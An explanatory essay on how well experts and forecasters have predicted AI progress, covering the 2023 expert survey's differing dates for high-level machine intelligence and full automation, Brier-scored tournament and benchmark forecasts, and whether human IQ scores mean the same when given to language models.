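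AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends a report and its accompanying code, which lets anyone repeat the analysis with different choices. Portfolio's account of the newest survey still gives separate dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL).

### Which date people report

Adamczewski also checked which of the 2023 dates other researchers use by looking at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, which is a small sample. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. One of the six is about real interest rates, where it matters a great deal whether the milestone is 24 or 93 years away.

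News reports also emphasize the HLMI forecast. The headline of VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* uses only that forecast, and the article doesn't mention FAOL until much later. ViveUSA, a Spanish-language news site, opened its report with the HLMI date of 2047 and attributed the forecast to all 2,778 researchers in the survey, although 1,714 had answered that question.

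ViveUSA gives the 2116 date later in its article and explains the gap by saying that jobs won't necessarily disappear as soon as machines can outperform people at any task. But AI Impacts told both groups of respondents to ignore whether the technology would be adopted.

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, and AI Impacts wrote on its blog that the two questions "got very different answers". The HLMI date is probably repeated more often because it comes first and makes a better story. HLMI is also closer to what most people mean by AGI, so some writers may have had good reason to choose its date. Sarma and colleagues give the 2047 date when they describe expert surveys, then cite the question about full automation as an example of how much framing matters.

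Adamczewski suggests that anyone with room for only one sentence say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is much better than a single year because it shows how uncertain the forecast is. But it hides how much the answers to the two questions differ. The two dates from the latest survey, 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, show that difference.

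## How accurate earlier forecasts have been

The latest Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) forecasts a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Unless HLMI arrives earlier, nobody can score that forecast until then, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of its accuracy. If HLMI arrived in 2050, for example, that would not prove the 50% estimate wrong.

Forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions, on subjects such as benchmark scores, company revenues and individual tasks. Enough of these can now be checked to show the size and direction of the errors.

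### Errors in years and Brier scores

If someone predicted a date, the error is the number of years between the prediction and the event. If she gave a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability she gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

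The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a real example. In 2022, 169 people forecast this and many other events in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts in the relevant field had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question are:

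- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets for answering 50%. But judging a forecaster requires an average over many questions, because one bad score can be bad luck. Someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 100 unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen.

### Predictions from the 1950s and 1960s

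Early AI researchers made some famously bad predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, which is close to predicting HLMI by 1985. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

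People remember these predictions because they failed so badly, and they may not represent what the field believed. In Donald Michie's 1972 poll, many of the computer scientists correctly expected machines to take at least 50 years to reach adult-level intelligence.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years from when it was made. This wait stayed about the same length over the decades, which suggests that people were mostly guessing. If they had been learning about a fixed date, the wait should have shortened as the years passed.

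Armstrong and Sotala also reported that they couldn't tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts. Katja Grace later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed. The data didn't record who was an expert, and the column they had used described the kind of argument behind each prediction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did. People still cite the paper as proof that experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive, but its data don't support that claim.

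The correction doesn't affect the finding about 15 to 25 years. A larger problem with that finding is that the collection consists mostly of public statements, and someone who expects AI in 20 years has more reason to publish a prediction than someone who expects it in 200.

### How ESPAI's task forecasts turned out

ESPAI's forecasts for individual tasks are much easier to check than its dates for HLMI. In the table below, the 2016 forecasts are from the first paper on the survey and are rounded to the nearest year. The 2023 forecast is from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 forecast is from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

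| Task | Survey | 50% date | First strong claim | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2020 | July 2019 | The program beat professionals at a six-player table, not in a tournament |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | 2025 | March 2020 | The program played a standard set of 57 games |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | 2022 | Little |
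| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | None | Demonstrations rarely test speed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | November 2025 | The model took the previous year's paper |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | No agreed date | Nobody is responsible for judging it |
| Solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof |

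The researchers' forecasts were about right for poker, four or five years too late for essays and Atari games, and at least four years too early for laundry. The payment website is probably feasible already, since one model METR tested in March 2026 could complete about half of METR's software tasks that take people 16 hours.

The largest errors have been in mathematics. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, 25 years earlier than researchers had forecast in 2016. By 2023 they had moved their forecast to the mid-2030s or earlier, which was still too late. If OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations holds up, AI will have solved a Millennium Prize problem 28 years earlier than a forecast made less than two years before.

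Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and concluded that the experts had got the pace of progress "just right". That was a reasonable verdict at the time. Machines had missed the forecast dates for laundry and the video game *Angry Birds* but had managed essays earlier than expected, and the long-range forecasts in mathematics had not yet proved wrong.

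Any check made today will tend to make researchers look too cautious, because a task forecast for 2050 can have a completion date in the table only if AI did it early. If that task is wiring a house and robots can't do it until 2090, nobody will be able to measure the error for decades.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT is a better test because its organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. It ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had come due. Four were about AI test results. These are the probabilities that participants had given to what happened:

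| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts.

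The same groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as they actually did, and experts expected 60 times as much. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but not by enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored the simple rules. Even so, forecasters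 need a good reason to depart from the current trend.

Participants in an earlier prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to a review published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

### LEAP's first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, began only in 2025, so few of its questions have been settled. One of the clearest settled questions concerns the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

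The percentages are less precise than they sound because the hard section had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the report. A score of 33% therefore means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Counted as a group, the best models went from three problems to five, a much smaller jump than from one to five. The forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was still too low.

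LEAP's question about Millennium Prize problems shows how a forecast can score well even if the forecasters didn't expect the event so soon. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, that forecast gets a good Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. But LEAP didn't ask how likely a solution was by 2026, and most of the panel would probably have given a very low number.

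Forecasters did better in a separate survey that asked early in 2025 for benchmark scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares most of the answers with the results, and Lifland and Kokotajlo give the figures for SWE-bench Verified:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
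| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 81% |

Two forecasts were too low, one was too high and one was almost exactly right. This suggests that forecasters often underestimate AI, but not always, at least over a single year.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups in October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had done better but were also too slow, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His evidence includes these forecasts, several of them his own:

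| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

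Todd's figure of 53% for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's 33%, perhaps because the two figures come from different models or sets of problems. Both are far above what the panel expected.

He blames two mistakes for his misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the old one. He also thought about score gains in points rather than ratios. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another 18 months, while doubling every six months gives 32%. A score above 50% can't double again, but the two methods give very different forecasts when scores start low.

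Todd's choice of questions weakens his ranking. He took them from an essay he wrote in 2025, the LEAP surveys he had answered and a few well-known predictions, so they aren't a random sample of AI forecasts. Many concern mathematics and programming, where models have improved especially fast. He also judges his own forecasts, though he reports his misses. He counts three of his five formal LEAP forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

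Todd wrote in October, but several of the forecasts were for December 2026. Those that AI had already exceeded could be counted as too low, but none could be counted as too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 might still prove too high. All the results also come from the same 18 months, so a single unexpected acceleration could have caused most of the errors.

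Todd's finding about company leaders is the hardest to apply to AGI. He says that anyone who had assumed that things promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well". That could mean that leaders' predictions are up to a year too early, or that things take up to three times as long as leaders say. Both interpretations give the same range for a six-month prediction, but for a prediction of AGI within five years, the first gives up to six years and the second up to 15.

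Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little visible change in employment or GDP by now.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, by giving each numerical prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means the world is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. Their estimate of the overall pace was about 0.65 in February 2026, and they raised it to about 0.75 in July.

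The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, dividing those months by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives 28 to 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay, and in February they put the period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

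The overall figure hides large differences:

- **Programming tests:** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%. Some of the shortfall may be the benchmark's fault, since OpenAI later found that many of its tests rejected correct solutions.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario's largest company was earning $38 billion a year, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.
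- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizons:** Progress was at 1.04 times the intended pace, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions before averaging and got between 58% and 66%. Without grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They prefer the grouped figure, but another grader could reasonably have reported that the scenario was much closer to events.

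Progress has run at 65–84% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. The scenario was therefore too fast, but it was much closer than most forecasts made in the same period. The comparison is a little unfair to the other forecasters, because *AI 2027* used its authors' most likely year rather than their median.

### Predictions that came too early

A website called the AI Forecast Ledger tracks well-known public predictions. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11, of which five had been settled and only one was a success. The four failures were:

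- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years
- Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Musk repeated his prediction at Davos three weeks after the deadline, with the date moved to 2026 or 2027.

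The Ledger's failure rate of 80% is compatible with Todd's conclusion that people usually underestimate AI, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions and cautious forecasts rarely get much attention. Its verdicts, which two AI models check, also depend on how it interprets each claim. For example, it counts Hinton as wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows he was wrong to advise against training more of them, but not whether software reads scans better than they do.

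Even the one successful forecast is doubtful. The Ledger credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting an olympiad gold medal by 2025, as part of a bet with Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had given it at least a 16% chance, which was closer than Christiano's 8%, but he hadn't said that it would probably happen.

Predictions about jobs have done worse than predictions about ability. Altman told a conference in 2026 that his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to Thubron in *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong*. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. Amodei warned in 2025 that half of such jobs could disappear within five years. His warning hasn't failed yet, since the deadline is 2030, but he has softened it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman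 and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* notes that both men changed their tone as their companies prepared to go public.

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Hanania says he thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Success at predicting AI's improvement is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting how much disruption it will cause.

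### What benchmark errors imply for human-level dates

It is tempting to reason that if experts put a mathematics milestone 25 years too late, their date for HLMI must also be much too late. This doesn't follow, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Its date is the date of the last one:

T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Suppose a researcher expects AI to master programming in 2035, mathematics in 2050 and house wiring in 2060. Her date for HLMI is 2060, because HLMI requires all three. If AI masters programming and mathematics in 2026, her forecasts for them were nine and 24 years too late, but her date for HLMI is still 2060. Results for the ESPAI tasks suggest that this could happen, since AI managed mathematics much earlier than forecast but laundry later.

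The errors matter more if one kind of progress speeds up the others. If AI can program and do research much sooner than expected, it could help build better robots, which would bring the wiring date forward too. The errors also matter more for forecasts of narrower milestones. Someone who underestimated progress in programming has a direct reason to move her date for an automated AI researcher earlier, but much less reason to change her date for FAOL.

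Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a forecast that may have gone wrong in this broader way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then worked out when developers would have that much, given the growth in hardware and improvements in algorithms. Her central date was in the 2050s. The essay argues that her main assumptions have held up very well but that the date now looks about 20 years too late. AGI hasn't arrived by most definitions, so that judgement compares her date with newer forecasts rather than with the actual outcome.

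Forecasters have also struggled to judge how far to revise their estimates. During 2025 a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast, as he explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Within months, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had exceeded his expectations twice in a row, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for software engineering in January 2026 and a month later called them "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

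These reversals are a reason to give wider ranges as well as earlier dates. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. People who expected rapid progress and people who didn't were both far too confident.

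A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The tournament's question about AGI, which will be settled in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would barely distinguish the two groups.

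## Whether an IQ score means the same for a machine as for a person

Psychologists use puzzles such as finding the missing shape in a grid because people who do well on them also tend to do well at school and at work, though few jobs involve such puzzles. Anyone who concludes from a model's score of 136 that machines will soon do people's jobs is assuming that the same connection holds for machines, but it may not.

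### Why the score is informative about a person

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that scores on two such tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Someone with an above-average vocabulary is therefore probably above average at mentally rotating shapes.

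Spearman summarised the pattern with a single general factor, g. In its simplest form:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢg + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on test i, and αᵢ is the score expected of someone with average g. The loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly scores on that test depend on g, and εᵢ covers everything else, including luck and skills that only that test requires. The general factor, g, accounts for 40–50% of the differences between people's scores.

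An IQ score is mainly an estimate of g, the general factor of intelligence, and the choice of test matters little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which the general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95.

The factor also predicts results beyond IQ tests. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that general ability at 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall achievement in national exams at 16. The correlation with job performance is weaker. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for flaws in their data, and lowered it to 0.31. Squaring these correlations shows that mental ability accounts for 26% of the differences in job performance on the old estimate and about 10% on the new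 one. Even for people, then, IQ is only a modest guide to how well someone will do a job.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Some think it is a real property of the brain, such as the speed or efficiency of its processing. If so, a machine needn't have anything like it. Others, following a 1916 proposal by Godfrey Thomson, think that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If they are right, a machine could have some of these abilities and lack others that nearly always accompany them in people.

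### A short program with an IQ of 96

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, of Monash University in Australia, showed that a short program can get a roughly average IQ score. Their program, about 960 lines long, recognised common types of IQ question, such as number series, and applied simple rules to each. Its scores on 12 tests ranged from about 60 to 112 and averaged 96, which would put it ahead of about 39% of people.

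Sanghi and Dowe's program got an ordinary IQ score without the abilities that usually accompany one in a person. Someone with an IQ of 96 can usually hold down a job, follow the news and learn to drive, but the program could only answer IQ questions, and only some of those.

Defenders of machine IQ scores can reply that programmers put the question types into the 2003 program by hand, while nobody writes a rule for each kind of puzzle into a modern language model. The same model can also translate a contract or fix a computer program. This is a good reason to take its score more seriously than the 2003 program's, but the evidence comes from the other things people have seen the model do, and the score adds little to it.

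### Norms and measurement invariance

An IQ score compares the test-taker with a norm group made up entirely of people, and the publisher chooses questions that work well for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving such a test to a language model with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean what it means for a person.

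Their main objection is that nobody should compare the two groups' scores as measures of a trait without first checking for measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same trait in the same way in both groups. In symbols:

P(X | θ, group) = P(X | θ)

X is the set of answers and θ is the level of the trait. Among test-takers of equal ability, knowing which are people and which are machines should not help predict their answers.

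Suppose a test has 20 word questions and 20 shape puzzles, all equally hard for people, and that people and models with the same total typically get it like this:

| | Word questions right | Shape puzzles right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Models | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The publisher's table converts only the total score to an IQ, so any person or model with a total of 28 gets the same IQ. An employer who knows that people with this IQ usually solve 70% of shape puzzles would expect the same from a model, but it would solve only 40%. No single level of ability could produce both rows, because the models score higher than the people on words but lower on shapes.

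A different pattern of results across a whole group violates invariance, but one person's uneven results don't, since individuals vary. Researchers can check for a group difference by estimating the loadings, λᵢ, separately for people and models and comparing them. For Tracking AI's offline puzzles, this would require many people's and models' answers to each question, but Lott doesn't publish the models' answers.

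Sühr and colleagues warn that a model can get a very human-looking result on a personality test by choosing the same answer every time. Some of the questions are worded in the opposite direction, so constant answers partly cancel out and average out near the middle of the scale, where most people's averages also lie.

This objection doesn't apply to the claim that GPT-5.6 solved more of these puzzles than most people would. That claim is only about right answers, so it doesn't require measurement invariance. Concluding that GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than most people does require it, because intelligence is a trait inferred from those answers.

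### Language models on the Wechsler scale

Researchers at Google used a much broader test than Tracking AI's in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday et al., 2024). They gave ten models most of the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, turning each question into a prompt. Clinical psychologists marked the answers as they would a patient's.

Adapting the Wechsler test for AI models caused problems. Its norms depend on the test-taker's age, so the researchers had to choose an age group for the models and picked 25 to 29. When told to listen, some models replied that they couldn't hear. The researchers dropped a task with physical blocks and every test of processing speed. Without the speed tests they couldn't calculate a full IQ, so they reported separate scores on the usual scale, with a human mean of 100.

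These are the results for six models that could read images, as Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reported them in 2026:

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

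GPT-4o scored higher than 99.7% of people on verbal tests but lower than 99.7% on picture tests. Its three scores average 116, but this average doesn't represent how it did on any of the three.

It's possible to estimate how unusual this would be in a person. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate at 0.5, the difference between them also has a standard deviation of 15:

√(15² + 15² − 2 × 0.5 × 15 × 15) = 15

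GPT-4o had a verbal score of 141 and a perceptual score of 58, a gap of 83 points, or 5.5 standard deviations. If the normal curve holds that far out, about one person in 60 million would have a gap that large in that direction. Every model in the table had a gap of at least 64 points, so a mismatch that is almost impossible in people was typical of these models.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier. For newer ones, the researchers wrote their own test, the AIQ Benchmark, with nine sections that resemble the Wechsler tasks but become much harder. The longest string of digits on the Wechsler test has nine items, for example, while theirs has 1,600. They gave it to successive versions of Google's Gemini. These are the percentages that three of the larger versions got right:

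| Task | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a string of digits | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Balancing scales, described in words | 62% | 90% | 97% |
| Balancing scales, shown in pictures | 28% | 69% | 97% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 36% | 62% | 80% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55% | 63% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that progress is uneven and that visual weaknesses may reflect a basic limit in how developers build these models. Their newest results weaken the second conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on the scales in words and in pictures. It also scored 25 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro at finding missing objects, the skill they describe as largely stagnant.

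The AIQ Benchmark has no human norms, so none of these percentages can be converted to an IQ. Gemini's 80% on visual patterns might be better or worse than the average person's score. The Wechsler results come from 2024 models, so they don't show that current AI can't handle pictures, and the results for those models' successors can't be placed on the same scale.

### Leaked questions and practice

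A model that has seen the questions in training can do well without solving them, so Lott keeps a set of questions offline. Even so, a model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, with their solutions, from books and websites.

Practice also raises people's scores. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that retaking a test of mental ability raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly four IQ points. Few would say that these people had become more intelligent between the two tests. The norms come mostly from people with little practice, so a heavily practised person or model gets a score that overstates how well they would handle unfamiliar problems.

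The best way to tell practice from general skill is to change the puzzles. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu started a well-known dispute about this in 2023. They wrote new matrix puzzles, like those in IQ tests but with digits instead of shapes, and gave them to 40 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. GPT-3 solved 80% of them, and the students just under 60%. GPT-3 also did well on letter puzzles such as "If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to?"

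In 2024 Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, printing the new order in the question. Someone who understands a rule such as "move the last letter one step forward" can apply it to any order. People got about three-quarters of the answers right, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got fewer than half. In a later study, Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the digit puzzles from its usual place in the bottom right corner. People coped with the change, but the models' scores fell sharply.

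Webb and his colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet mostly tests counting. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, a model has to keep track of positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs to do the counting, it did about as well as people. If they are right, the altered puzzles exposed a weakness in counting rather than an inability to see the analogy.

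Models that reason at length before answering have had similar trouble. Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini matrix puzzles in text form, and it solved 86.6%. They then made the puzzles longer, widened the range of values and added irrelevant details to imitate imperfect perception of the shapes. Its score fell to 17.0%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight options. DeepSeek's R1 fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. The researchers didn't test people on the harder puzzles, so some of the drop may come from difficulties that people would have too.

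Both models were over a year old when GPT-5.6 scored 136. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggest that the newest models adapt much better. The altered puzzles are therefore strong evidence that a high score in 2023 or 2025 could depend on a familiar format, but weaker evidence that the same is true of models from late 2026.

### The same puzzles in words and in pictures

Tracking AI gives some models the 35 Mensa Norway puzzles in both formats, which allows a direct check on how much the format matters. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists the scores from April 2026, including both results for eight models:

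| Model | In words | As images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 110 | 79 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 106 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Claude 4.6 Opus scored in the top 3% of people or the bottom 12%, depending on the test's format. A written description can make a puzzle much easier, because saying that a triangle turns 90 degrees in each box almost gives the answer away.

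The strangest result is GPT-5.4 Pro's 73 on the text version, which on Lott's scale corresponds to only nine right answers out of 35. Random guessing would give about six, yet the same model got 33 right from the images. A model that can work out nearly every rule from the pictures can't plausibly be so bad at reasoning, so its text answers may have been affected by a technical fault, such as an unreadable format. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports a similarly puzzling gap for the later GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 130 on the unpublished questions and 73 on the public ones. Contamination would have raised the score on the public questions instead.

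Across all eight models, the correlation between the two formats is almost exactly zero. It rises to 0.73 if GPT-5.4 Pro is excluded because its result is probably faulty. Whether the two formats seem to measure the same thing therefore depends on one model's result.

The image scores are a fairer comparison with people than the text scores, because no norm group has taken Mensa Norway's puzzles as Lott's written descriptions. Some people would find the descriptions much harder than the pictures, since they would have to imagine nine boxes from a paragraph of text. The best argument for the text version is that it separates reasoning from eyesight. Psychologists also adapt tests for people who can't see, but they then need norms from people who took the adapted test. Lott's decision to put the image scores on his front page was an improvement.

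### The top of a 35-question test

A short test can't separate the best performers. ETtoday reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and the vision versions all scored 136 on the offline questions, but one of these models might still be much better than the others at harder puzzles.

Near the top of the Mensa Norway scale, a few questions greatly change how rare a score appears. Three more right answers raise a score from 136 to 145, and the share of people who score higher falls from one in 122 to one in 741.

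Suppose a model can solve 90% of all puzzles of this type. On a test of 35 it would get 31.5 right on average, for an IQ of about 140. The standard deviation would be:

√(35 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8 questions, or about 5.3 IQ points

Its score could therefore easily fall anywhere between 130 and the maximum of 151, depending on which 35 puzzles the test contained. Lott averages seven runs, which reduces the effect of the model's inconsistency. But every run uses the same 35 puzzles, so averaging can't correct for an unusually easy or hard selection. Differences of a few points between leading models are almost no evidence of which is better at puzzles in general.

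Harder questions, like those in the AIQ Benchmark, raise a test's ceiling but make it hard to compare scores dependably with people's, because a question that hardly anyone can answer is useless for norming. A publisher would need to test huge numbers of people to find enough who could reverse a string of even 30 digits, and nobody could reverse 1,600.

### Time, memory and attempts

People have 25 minutes for the Mensa Norway test, or 43 seconds per puzzle. The norms reflect this time pressure, since many people would get more answers right with another hour. The limit means little for a model, which can work on several puzzles at once or run in a slower setting, such as Grok's Expert Mode, that uses extra computation for each answer.

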